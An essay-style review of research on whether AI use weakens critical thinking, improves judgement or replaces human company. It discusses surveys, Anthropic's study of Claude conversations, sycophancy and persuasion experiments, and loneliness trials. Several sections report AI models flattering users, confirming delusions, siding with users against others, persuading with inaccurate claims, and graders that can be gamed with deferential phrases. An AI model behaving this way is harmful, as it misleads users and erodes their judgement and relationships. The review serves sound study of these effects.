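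These results may show overreliance on AI or good sense. A worker who has learned that a chatbot rarely misspells a word has no reason to check its spelling. Lee and colleagues didn't record whether the AI's answers were right, so they can't tell whether participants' confidence was justified. They also noticed that some participants confused putting less effort into the task with putting less effort into thinking critically about it.

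The participants' explanations are more worrying than the averages. Some said they didn't know enough about the subject to check the AI's answer, and others said they didn't have time. One sales representative, who risked losing his job if he missed his daily quota, said he didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". Of the 319 participants, 116 mentioned avoiding a bad outcome as a reason to think critically, and only 13 mentioned improving their skills. Most of them are probably not paid for what they can do without AI, as professional Go players are.

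Many participants skipped critical thinking when a task seemed trivial. Lee and colleagues warn, as Bainbridge did about factories, that people who think hard only when the stakes are high get little practice for those occasions. But the survey didn't measure anyone's ability to think, so it can't show whether that ability had declined.

### Gerlich's survey and the direction of cause

In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) studied 666 people through surveys and interviews and found that frequent users of AI tools had lower critical thinking scores. They also did more cognitive offloading, which he thinks explains the link. Younger people depended more on AI and scored lower than older people. More educated people scored higher whether or not they used AI.

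The data don't support the headline conclusion that AI use erodes critical thinking. Suppose 20-year-olds use AI ten times a week and average 60 on a critical thinking test, while 50-year-olds use it twice a week and average 70 because they have more experience. Heavy users will score lower even if AI has no effect on anyone. A researcher can compare people of the same age, but people also differ in ways that are harder to measure, such as how much they enjoy a difficult problem. Someone who dislikes hard thinking has more reason to hand it to a chatbot and will probably do worse on the test.

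The link with offloading doesn't show that AI use weakens thinking either. If people who find thinking difficult offload more of it and also use more AI, the three measures will be correlated as Gerlich describes. To show that AI use leads to offloading, and offloading to weaker thinking, he would need to know which came first.

Gerlich counts recommendation algorithms and virtual assistants as AI tools, so his results aren't specifically about chatbots. He also cites Sparrow, Liu and Wegner's work as evidence that frequent search engine use made people remember less, but their experiments didn't compare frequent and infrequent searchers. In September 2025 the journal published Gerlich's correction to an error in a table.

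Self-reports can also be unreliable, because someone who has stopped checking answers may not notice. The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot, for example, didn't notice that they had learned less. Conversely, a person who has read that AI makes people lazy may start describing herself that way.

Surveying the same people repeatedly would help. Huang and colleagues did this with Chinese teenagers in *AI Technology Panic* (2024) and found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict later mental health problems. The study wasn't about thinking skills. A similar study of reliance and judgement would need to test people's unaided performance each time, because asking them how well they think would repeat the weakness of the earlier surveys. Even then, a new job could change both how much someone uses AI and how much practice they get.

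### What people ask Claude to decide

Usage records avoid the problem of faulty memory, because they contain what people actually typed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone less in charge of her own life:

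- Her beliefs about the world could become less accurate.
- She could adopt judgements about right and wrong, or about what matters, that don't reflect her own values.
- She could take actions that don't reflect her values.

The study is more about agency than skill. It doesn't count losing the ability to navigate by the stars as disempowerment if a person has GPS. But someone who writes well could still be disempowered if she sends her sister a message that Claude wrote and that she doesn't really mean.

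A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe distortion of beliefs might involve Claude confirming a delusion about a government plot. Severe distortion of values might involve a user who trusts only Claude's moral guidance, and severe distortion of actions might involve a user who hands over many decisions in different parts of life. Software then grouped and summarised similar conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages.

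Severe cases were rare. The paper gives a rate of 0.076% for beliefs, or 760 conversations per million. The other figures below are converted from the approximate rates in Anthropic's own summary.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases per million | Moderate cases per million |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 760 | 4,100 |
| Value judgements | 480 | 4,800 |
| Actions | 170 | 8,800 |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases involving beliefs among them. The risk also depends on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

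The ratings are rough. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". Small errors matter a lot when cases are so rare. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would produce 500 false cases per million, about two-thirds of the number found for beliefs. The first filter also missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the true number higher. In many of the conversations flagged because the user treated Claude as an authority, the user was actually making Claude call them "Master".

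Users mostly asked for what Claude gave them. In the cases involving beliefs, Claude's most common mistake was to agree with a claim it should have questioned, and users then built on its agreement. Some started out suspecting that they were being watched and ended up with an elaborate conspiracy theory. In the cases involving actions, users often asked for complete messages to a partner or someone they were dating. Claude sometimes supplied the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending.

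All of this measures the potential for harm, because the researchers saw only single conversations and not what happened in users' lives. They found signs in the text that users' beliefs had become distorted in about 480 conversations per million, and that their actions had in about 180. Some users came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These counts leave out anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude. We also can't tell how many of the people with regrets would have sent a worse message without help.

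Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The company also supplied the conversations, and its own models rated them. Outsiders can apply the published rating instructions to other chatbots, but they can't check the original conversations. The other two authors had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* and were already worried about the loss of human control.

### Ratings and the trend over time

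Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations and looked for potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. For all three, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

People rated conversations below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, but this is partly because the researchers found many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings are therefore least useful as a warning of distorted beliefs, the kind of distortion that is most often severe.

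Developers can build this problem into an AI system if they train it on people's preferences. They often do this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers by how much people would like them. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and scored them with one of Anthropic's preference models. Although users seemed to like answers that took over their judgement, choosing the top-scoring answers made Claude neither much more nor much less likely to do so.

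Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, although they stayed below 10% of the sample. People were discussing more personal topics by then, but the rate also rose within those topics.

The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, so the new models don't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, people may have stopped complaining about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the remaining feedback. People who rate conversations also differ from typical users. The trend is worth continuing to measure, but it doesn't show that the average user is becoming more dependent.

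### Dependency as a diagnosis

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* and the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, recognises "AI dependency" as a diagnosis. The WHO does recognise gaming disorder, which requires a loss of control over gaming that seriously disrupts a person's life, normally for at least a year. Using something every day, or missing it when it is gone, would not meet that standard.

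Some researchers have developed questionnaires for AI dependency. In *Generative artificial intelligence dependency* (2025), Goh, Hartanto and Majeed found that people with higher dependency scores made more everyday mental slips. They also tended to procrastinate, which could easily be a cause of heavy AI use, since a chatbot is most tempting when a deadline is close. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux argue that such scales may be well constructed but lack a clear account of what they measure.

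Sharma and colleagues also rated conversations for "reliance and dependency", and Anthropic puts severe cases at about one in 2,500. Users in these cases said things like "I can't get through my day without you". They may well need help, but researchers can't tell from a single conversation whether someone has had a problem for a year.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. But Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them. Anthropic also hopes that AI will help civilisation become wiser. OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, says that its assistant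 should help users rather than flatter them. The October 2025 version also says that the assistant should support people's ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging emotional reliance.

Claude sometimes fell short of these aims, most obviously when it confirmed a delusion. Anthropic says that flattery and excessive agreement have declined with each generation of models, but that reducing them further won't be enough, because users often willingly let Claude make judgements for them.

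It is sensible to judge AI help by whether people endorse it on reflection, but a company can't learn that from a thumbs up. The chess players who pressed the button more every week would have looked satisfied, yet many wanted to train without it. To apply this standard, a developer would have to ask people weeks later whether they were glad to have had the help.

It is also unclear how an AI system should behave when someone wants a direct answer. In their preference-model test, Sharma and colleagues counted directly answering a question about values as taking over the user's judgement, but did not count asking the user what she values. Yet a woman who asks whether her message to her sister sounds cruel may be better served by "yes" than by a question about her values. The grading model also sometimes rated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know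 best". A developer could therefore improve a system's score by adding such phrases, without giving users any more control over their lives.

No comparable measure exists of whether AI is making civilisation wiser. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations that might weaken people's judgement but not those that might strengthen it, so a low rate of severe cases is not evidence that users are becoming wiser.

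## Whether AI improves people's judgement

To find out whether AI makes people wiser, researchers first need to decide what wisdom is and how to measure it.

Psychologists have proposed several definitions of wisdom, which overlap a good deal. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, describe it as a set of strategies for problems that people can't solve by calculation, for instance because their aims conflict or they can't estimate the odds of what will happen. In one example, Willa's children are quarrelling bitterly about money, and she persuades them to compromise so that they will get on later. She can't calculate the answer, because money and a good relationship between siblings can't be measured in the same unit.

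Everyone has rules of thumb for such problems, but the rules often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice in the right situation. A wise person is good at telling which rule fits. According to Johnson and colleagues, most theories agree that this requires people to recognize the limits of their knowledge, take an interest in other viewpoints, balance different people's interests fairly and pay attention to what is unusual about the case. Most theories also include some concern for the common good.

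Wisdom therefore differs from knowledge, since a lawyer who knows everything about inheritance could still handle Willa's children badly. It also differs from having good answers. If Willa read her children a letter that a chatbot wrote, they might make peace, but she might be no better prepared for their next quarrel.

Taking advice can be wise. Johnson and colleagues describe a leading cardiologist who asks a junior colleague about a patient because she realises that he knows the patient's history better. She is wise because she can tell when he knows more than she does, which she would not need to do if she asked him about everything.

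Igor Grossmann, one of Johnson's co-authors, helped develop two ways to measure wise reasoning. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues gave people stories about social conflicts and asked them what would happen next and why. Raters then scored the answers for qualities such as admitting uncertainty and looking for a compromise. The later Situated Wise Reasoning Scale is a questionnaire in which people recall a recent conflict in detail, then rate how much they did things like trying to see it as an outsider would.

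Neither method measures whether people's decisions turn out well. Raters may also reward answers that merely sound wise, and because a chatbot can easily write such answers, people have to take the test without its help. So researchers also use questions with right answers, such as whether a news story is true or whether an event will happen by a certain date.

### Helping groups agree

The most direct attempt to help people balance their viewpoints is the Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It drafts statements for small groups that disagree about a political question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has six steps:

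1. Each member of the group writes down an opinion.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and a voting rule combines the predictions to pick a winner.
4. The members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, and picks one in the same way.
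6. The members choose between the original and revised statements, and give their own views again.

More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements gave weight to criticisms from people in the minority.

The 56% preference was narrow, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. Agreement also doesn't show good judgement, because a group can agree on a mistake. The system doesn't check facts, so a false statistic that all five members believe may end up in their shared statement.

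Members had to state their views and respond to a statement that took other people's views into account, which is good practice. But the machine did the hardest part, finding words that people on both sides could accept. The experiments didn't test whether members were any better at finding such words themselves afterwards.

### Changing beliefs and improving forecasts

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. A comparison group talked to it about something unrelated.

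Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when the AI tried to persuade people without counterevidence. The participants therefore seem to have changed their minds because the AI gave them good evidence.

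This result is impressive because many psychologists had thought that facts hardly affect such beliefs, but it is mainly a gain in knowledge. The participants also came to believe other conspiracy theories slightly less, which is closer to a change in judgement. However, they may have become more sceptical in general, and good judgement also requires accepting surprising claims that are true.

Forecasting is a stricter test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people six questions about the future. Some had an AI assistant instructed to reason like the best human forecasters. Others had one instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. A comparison group had a weaker AI that gave no predictions.

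Both assistants made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the comparison group's. Surprisingly, the assistant designed to give bad advice helped about as much as the good one. One unusual question partly explains this. With that question excluded, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

Even a biased forecast from a strong model may be a better starting point than an amateur's guess. People could have got all of this benefit by moving their forecasts towards the AI's number, without reasoning any better. To find out whether their reasoning had improved, the researchers would have needed to test everyone on new questions without the assistant.

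### Advice that takes the user's side

People who ask for advice about a quarrel often most need to hear how it looks to the other person, which sycophantic AI tends to leave out. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

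The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic version. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. The ratings from Claude's users showed a similar preference.

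The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often, which may be why people became less willing to make up with them. Every measure of wisdom described above includes seeking other viewpoints, so this is some of the clearest evidence that AI can make people's reasoning less wise, at least for a while.

However, the researchers could not check who was at fault in these conflicts, so some people may have been right to feel more confident. They also compared two versions of AI with each other, not with talking to a friend or thinking alone. Part of the difference could therefore come from the other version making people more conciliatory, which would count in favour of AI. Finally, they measured people's intentions just after the chat, not whether they later apologised.

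### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what people do when an AI is confidently wrong, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

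| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 46% |
| AI available, and right | 71% |
| AI available, but wrong | 32% |

People consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

The 80% figure exaggerates how much people surrendered. The AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, and people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who made the usual mistake and then saw the AI give the same answer would count as accepting its answer. The fall in correct answers from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the damage.

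People with access to an AI that was right half the time averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. On these figures, access would have raised the average score if the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. Real chatbots are right much more often than that on such puzzles, so trusting them is usually sensible.

The results on confidence are more worrying. People with AI were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident than the other AI users. People with AI were therefore worse at knowing the limits of their knowledge, even though their average score was higher.

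People can be more careful with AI answers when they have a reason to be. In a later experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without money or feedback. We can't tell whether the money or the feedback made the difference. These participants still solved only 46% of puzzles when an AI was available and wrong, compared with 64% when they had no AI.

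The experiments showed little sign that the AI weakened people's unaided reasoning. In the last two, everyone also had to solve one randomly placed puzzle without AI. People under ordinary conditions got it right 47% and 42% of the time, close to the 46% for people in the first experiment who never had AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison is between different groups of people and the sessions were short.

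### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people unusually good at changing minds. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had helped choose the topics, been paid to research them and could win up to £1,000.

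| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

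The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can write in a short time. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to a debater's length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. It would lose much of this advantage in a face-to-face conversation, or with a reader who skipped long messages.

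When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted better, perhaps because those conversations were about facts, or because the follow-up came after only two months. An AI that people talk to every day could renew its effect before it fades.

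### How the same power plants false beliefs

In the conspiracy study, AI changed people's minds by giving them a lot of specific evidence, nearly all of it true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people respond to specific claims whether or not they are true. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Inaccurate claims were linked as strongly as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

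These are correlations, but they make sense. In a typical conversation, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in about 14 minutes, too many for anyone to look up in that time. Someone willing to change her mind when she hears good evidence will also change it when she hears false evidence she can't tell from the real thing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them.

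Suppose that a conversation with AI moves people 13 points in whichever direction the AI argues. If the AI argues for the truth in 80% of conversations and against it in the rest, people move about 8 points towards the truth on average. If the split is even, the average movement is zero. The effect on a society's beliefs would then depend on the people who build and instruct the AI, and hardly at all on its users' judgement.

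It may be easier to persuade people of true claims than false ones, because true claims fit together and people who check them later will find support. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) mentions a test in which AI models seemed much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. But this advantage may depend on people having time to check, and a source other than the AI that made the claim.

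### Proposals for better collective reasoning

Some writers think that AI could greatly improve how societies work out what is true, if people build the right systems soon. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, and in the Forethought essay, suggests several kinds:

- **Forecasting systems.** Developers could train an AI only on text from before a certain date, then test it on what happened next. They could try many methods this way, which is hard to do with people because they can't forget the news.
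- **Reasoning aids.** An AI could point out contradictions in its user's views, explain a position as its supporters would, or flag dishonest tactics in an argument.
- **Research organisations.** A team could use AI to review the evidence on many subjects and publish every step, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for charities.
- **Independent evaluators.** They would report how truthful each AI is, and test whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing it with the AI.

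Finnveden also suggests some laws, such as a ban on companies paying to have an AI speak well of them and a ban on AIs systematically telling different audiences contradictory things.

He thinks the timing matters for several reasons. People will soon face difficult decisions about AI itself, and good advice will be of little use if it comes after they have decided. It may well come late, because developers can improve AI faster at tasks where they can quickly check the results, such as engineering, than at forecasting or philosophy. A new institution also needs years to earn trust.

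His most original reason is that people may accept a method only while they don't know which side it will favour. Two political parties might agree today to give weight to an AI's estimate of what a higher minimum wage would do. Once they have seen the estimate, the party that dislikes it has a reason to call the method unreliable.

Finnveden also thinks that good reasoning can reinforce itself. People who reason well are better at recognising which tools and sources help them reason, so they choose better ones and improve further, while people who reason badly may choose tools that make them worse. He worries, for example, that some people will ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find offensive, and so never discover that one of those views was right.

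This idea depends on people recognising good help, which the experiments partly test. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the AI that flattered them, and participants in the persuasion study couldn't tell which claims were false. In both cases, poor reasoning would reinforce itself instead. But the people who got money and feedback for their puzzle answers became better at rejecting bad advice. I therefore expect good reasoning to reinforce itself mainly where people soon find out whether they were right. That is promising for short-term forecasts, but much less so for moral questions or marriage advice.

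The blog series *Wise AI Wednesdays* focuses especially on wise AI advisers, as opposed to AI agents that act directly in the world. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber argues that such advisers could help humanity avoid catastrophe. He imagines that everyone has a trustworthy adviser whose methods other people and their advisers can also trust. If uncontrolled AI development were dangerous, the advisers would tell everyone so. Each person would know that everyone else had heard the same, which would make it easier to act together. Governments with good advisers could also find agreements that made all of them safer.

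Goldhaber lists many ways this could fail. The advisers might flatter people, share the biases of the companies that built them, or gradually take over human decisions. They might also take too long to build, or it might be too hard to check whether their advice is good.

His list leaves out the possibility that governments understand their situation perfectly and still don't cooperate. Two countries might both be safer if neither raced to build dangerous AI, but each might prefer to race no matter what the other did. Good advice would help them see this and design inspections to make an agreement possible, but it wouldn't by itself give either country a reason to keep the agreement.

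### Whether it matters who did the reasoning

Deferring to a wise adviser doesn't make a person wise. A king who always follows his excellent minister may govern well, but nobody would learn much about ruling from the king. If AI advisers worked as Goldhaber hopes, people might make better decisions while their own judgement stayed the same or declined.

Supporters of AI advisers can reply that the quality of a decision matters more than who reasoned it out. If a country avoids a war because its leaders took good advice, the people who would have died in it have no reason to care whether the leaders became wiser. I find this reply convincing for many public decisions, and for private ones where the aim is clear, such as choosing a pension.

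The argument is less convincing when someone is deciding what to aim for. An adviser can tell Willa which compromises have worked in other families, but she has to decide how much she minds if one child feels cheated. If she simply accepted the adviser's view, her decision might not reflect what she cares about, so it is hard to say she would be better off.

Even someone who cares only about good decisions needs enough judgement to choose an adviser. Suppose a woman makes the right decision 70% of the time alone, 90% with a candid adviser and 60% with a flattering one. If she picked an adviser at random, she would be right 75% of the time. She would do worse than alone only if she picked the flatterer more than two-thirds of the time. The people who talked to a sycophantic AI preferred it, but the experiment doesn't show how often they would have picked it over the other AI.

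She also has to notice if a good adviser becomes a bad one, so her dependence often won't meet the condition that users can detect a tool's errors. Finnveden also worries, much as Russell does, that if AI made all the important decisions, people could keep their influence without accurate beliefs about the world, and so would have less incentive to reason well. He isn't sure how important that incentive has been in the past.

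The reply is therefore a good defence of using AI advisers, but it doesn't support the claim that AI improves people's judgement. That defence also holds only while enough people can still judge the advisers.

### A decisive test

To test that claim, researchers would need to measure people's unaided judgement on new questions months later. They could randomly assign people to spend six months with an AI adviser, without one, or with an AI that asked for their own view first and then gave them the best case against it. Afterwards, everyone would work alone to forecast events, sort true news from false, rate their confidence, and explain how they would handle an unfamiliar family quarrel. Raters who didn't know which group each person was in would score the last task for wise reasoning.

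To have a good chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group at the end, and more at the start because some would drop out.

AI could in principle improve people's judgement. Grossmann and colleagues (2021) asked people to write about their social experiences every day for a month. Those who wrote about themselves in the third person came to reason more wisely about such experiences than those who wrote in the first person. A well-designed AI might have a similar effect.

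No published study appears to meet all of these requirements. The studies of conspiracy beliefs and political persuasion followed up with people months later, but mainly about opinions the AI had already discussed with them. The forecasting study never took the assistant away.

Rani and colleagues ran three sessions over four weeks in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The AI raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points while they were using it. When they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

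The study had no group without AI, so AI may not have caused this decline. People may have grown bored with the task, and they were probably tired by the end of each session. The later items may also have been harder. Scores at the start of a session, two weeks after people had last used the AI, are a better measure. These fell by 7 points between the first session and the last, which could easily be chance. So the study gives no evidence that people learned to spot fake news, and only weak evidence that they got worse.

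Rani and colleagues also looked at what the AI did in each conversation. People whose AI asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before they got help, while those whose AI gave the answer immediately tended to be worse. The numbers were small, and the AI may have behaved differently with people who already reasoned well. Still, the pattern fits the teaching experiments, in which students who could get answers on request generally learned less. This is a good reason to include an AI that asks for people's own views in any longer trial.

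## Whether AI brings people together or replaces company

The displacement hypothesis is that AI reduces contact between people. Someone who spends the evening talking to a chatbot might otherwise have phoned a friend, and asking it how to fix a tap removes a small reason to talk to a neighbour. The rival hypothesis is that AI relieves loneliness and prepares people for company, because they find it easier to approach others once they have rehearsed an awkward conversation or feel less desperate.

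The displacement hypothesis predicts that people will spend less time together, and the rival hypothesis predicts that they will spend more. To test these hypotheses, researchers have to measure loneliness separately from contact, because people can feel lonely in company, and a user of a companion chatbot could become less lonely while seeing fewer people.

### A warning from the early internet

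In *Internet paradox*, Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998) followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. People who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, keep up with fewer friends and feel lonelier. The researchers called this a paradox because people used the internet heavily for communication, which usually does them good. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) describes the effects as small but reliable. Newspapers presented the findings more dramatically, and *The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* cites a headline that began "Sad, Lonely".

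*Internet Paradox Revisited* followed 208 people from the same project for three years and found that the negative effects had largely faded. In a new sample of 406 people who had just bought a computer or television, internet use generally went with more social involvement and greater well-being. Extraverts and people with plenty of social support gained most, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse.

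These studies weren't randomised, so the original harm may never have been due to the internet. If it was, it may have faded because people learned to use the internet better or because more of their friends came online. Early findings about chatbots, good or bad, could fade in the same way. But email became more useful for socialising as people's friends got it, whereas chatbots don't put their users in touch with one another, so any harm from them may last longer.

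### Short-term relief

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness. In one experiment, a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people used a companion every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session than before it. On four of the seven days, they were significantly less lonely after the session than a comparison group without the chatbot.

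Participants rated their loneliness immediately after each chat, when any benefit would be greatest. Because they also rated it beforehand, they could guess what the researchers hoped to find. Erik Hermann, a marketing researcher quoted in Schoenberger's article on the study, calls the result evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness", which is a fair description.

Li, in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested whether daily relief from loneliness accumulates over time. Every day for two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Chatting with the chatbot reduced loneliness no more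 than writing in the journal did.

Students who text the same stranger for two weeks may end up with a new acquaintance, which a chatbot can't give them. New students are also unusually keen to make friends, so the result may not apply to housebound people. But it suggests that a university worried about loneliness should try pairing students before paying for a chatbot.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect compared with the games. Four weeks after the trial, the games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, a reminder that people can form a habit without emotional attachment.

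Very lonely people may benefit more. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that Chinese students with severe loneliness who used the companion chatbot Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months. But people who join a study at a low point often improve anyway, so the strength of this evidence depends on how similar the comparison students were to the Replika users.

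### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In a much larger trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Each person used either text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice.

The researchers also assigned the topics, letting some people discuss anything and giving others a daily prompt. For some the prompts were personal, such as what they were most grateful for, and for others they were impersonal, such as how historical events had shaped technology. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining one of three ways of communicating with one of the three kinds of topic.

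The trial had four main measures:

- loneliness, from 1 to 4
- socialising with family and friends, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5, including distress at being separated from it
- problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life

The mode people were randomly assigned clearly affected how long they talked. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day by text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. A company that wanted people to stay longer could therefore choose an engaging voice.

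The effects on loneliness were tiny. At equal levels of use, people in the voice groups were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely at the end than people in the text group, compared with a typical spread of 0.77 points between people. Personal topics left people about 0.03 points lonelier than open-ended ones, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

Even these comparisons aren't purely randomised, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, which the voices had changed. Someone who talked for six minutes a day was typical of the engaging-voice group but unusually keen for the text group, so comparing people with equal use can mean comparing different kinds of people.

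More alarmingly, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more as a result. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions that the researchers registered in advance, which were about voices and topics rather than time spent talking.

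Across all the groups, both loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the four weeks. Chatbots may have caused both changes by comforting people and replacing some of their company. A change of season might also explain them, and the trial had no group without AI to rule that out.

### Taking AI away

Later trials haven't lasted longer, but some have made better comparisons. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half, chosen at random, gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and the others for one day. Kraut, who led the early internet studies, was one of the researchers.

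Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

| Outcome | Effect of giving up AI for 14 days (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 |
| In-person contact | +0.18 |
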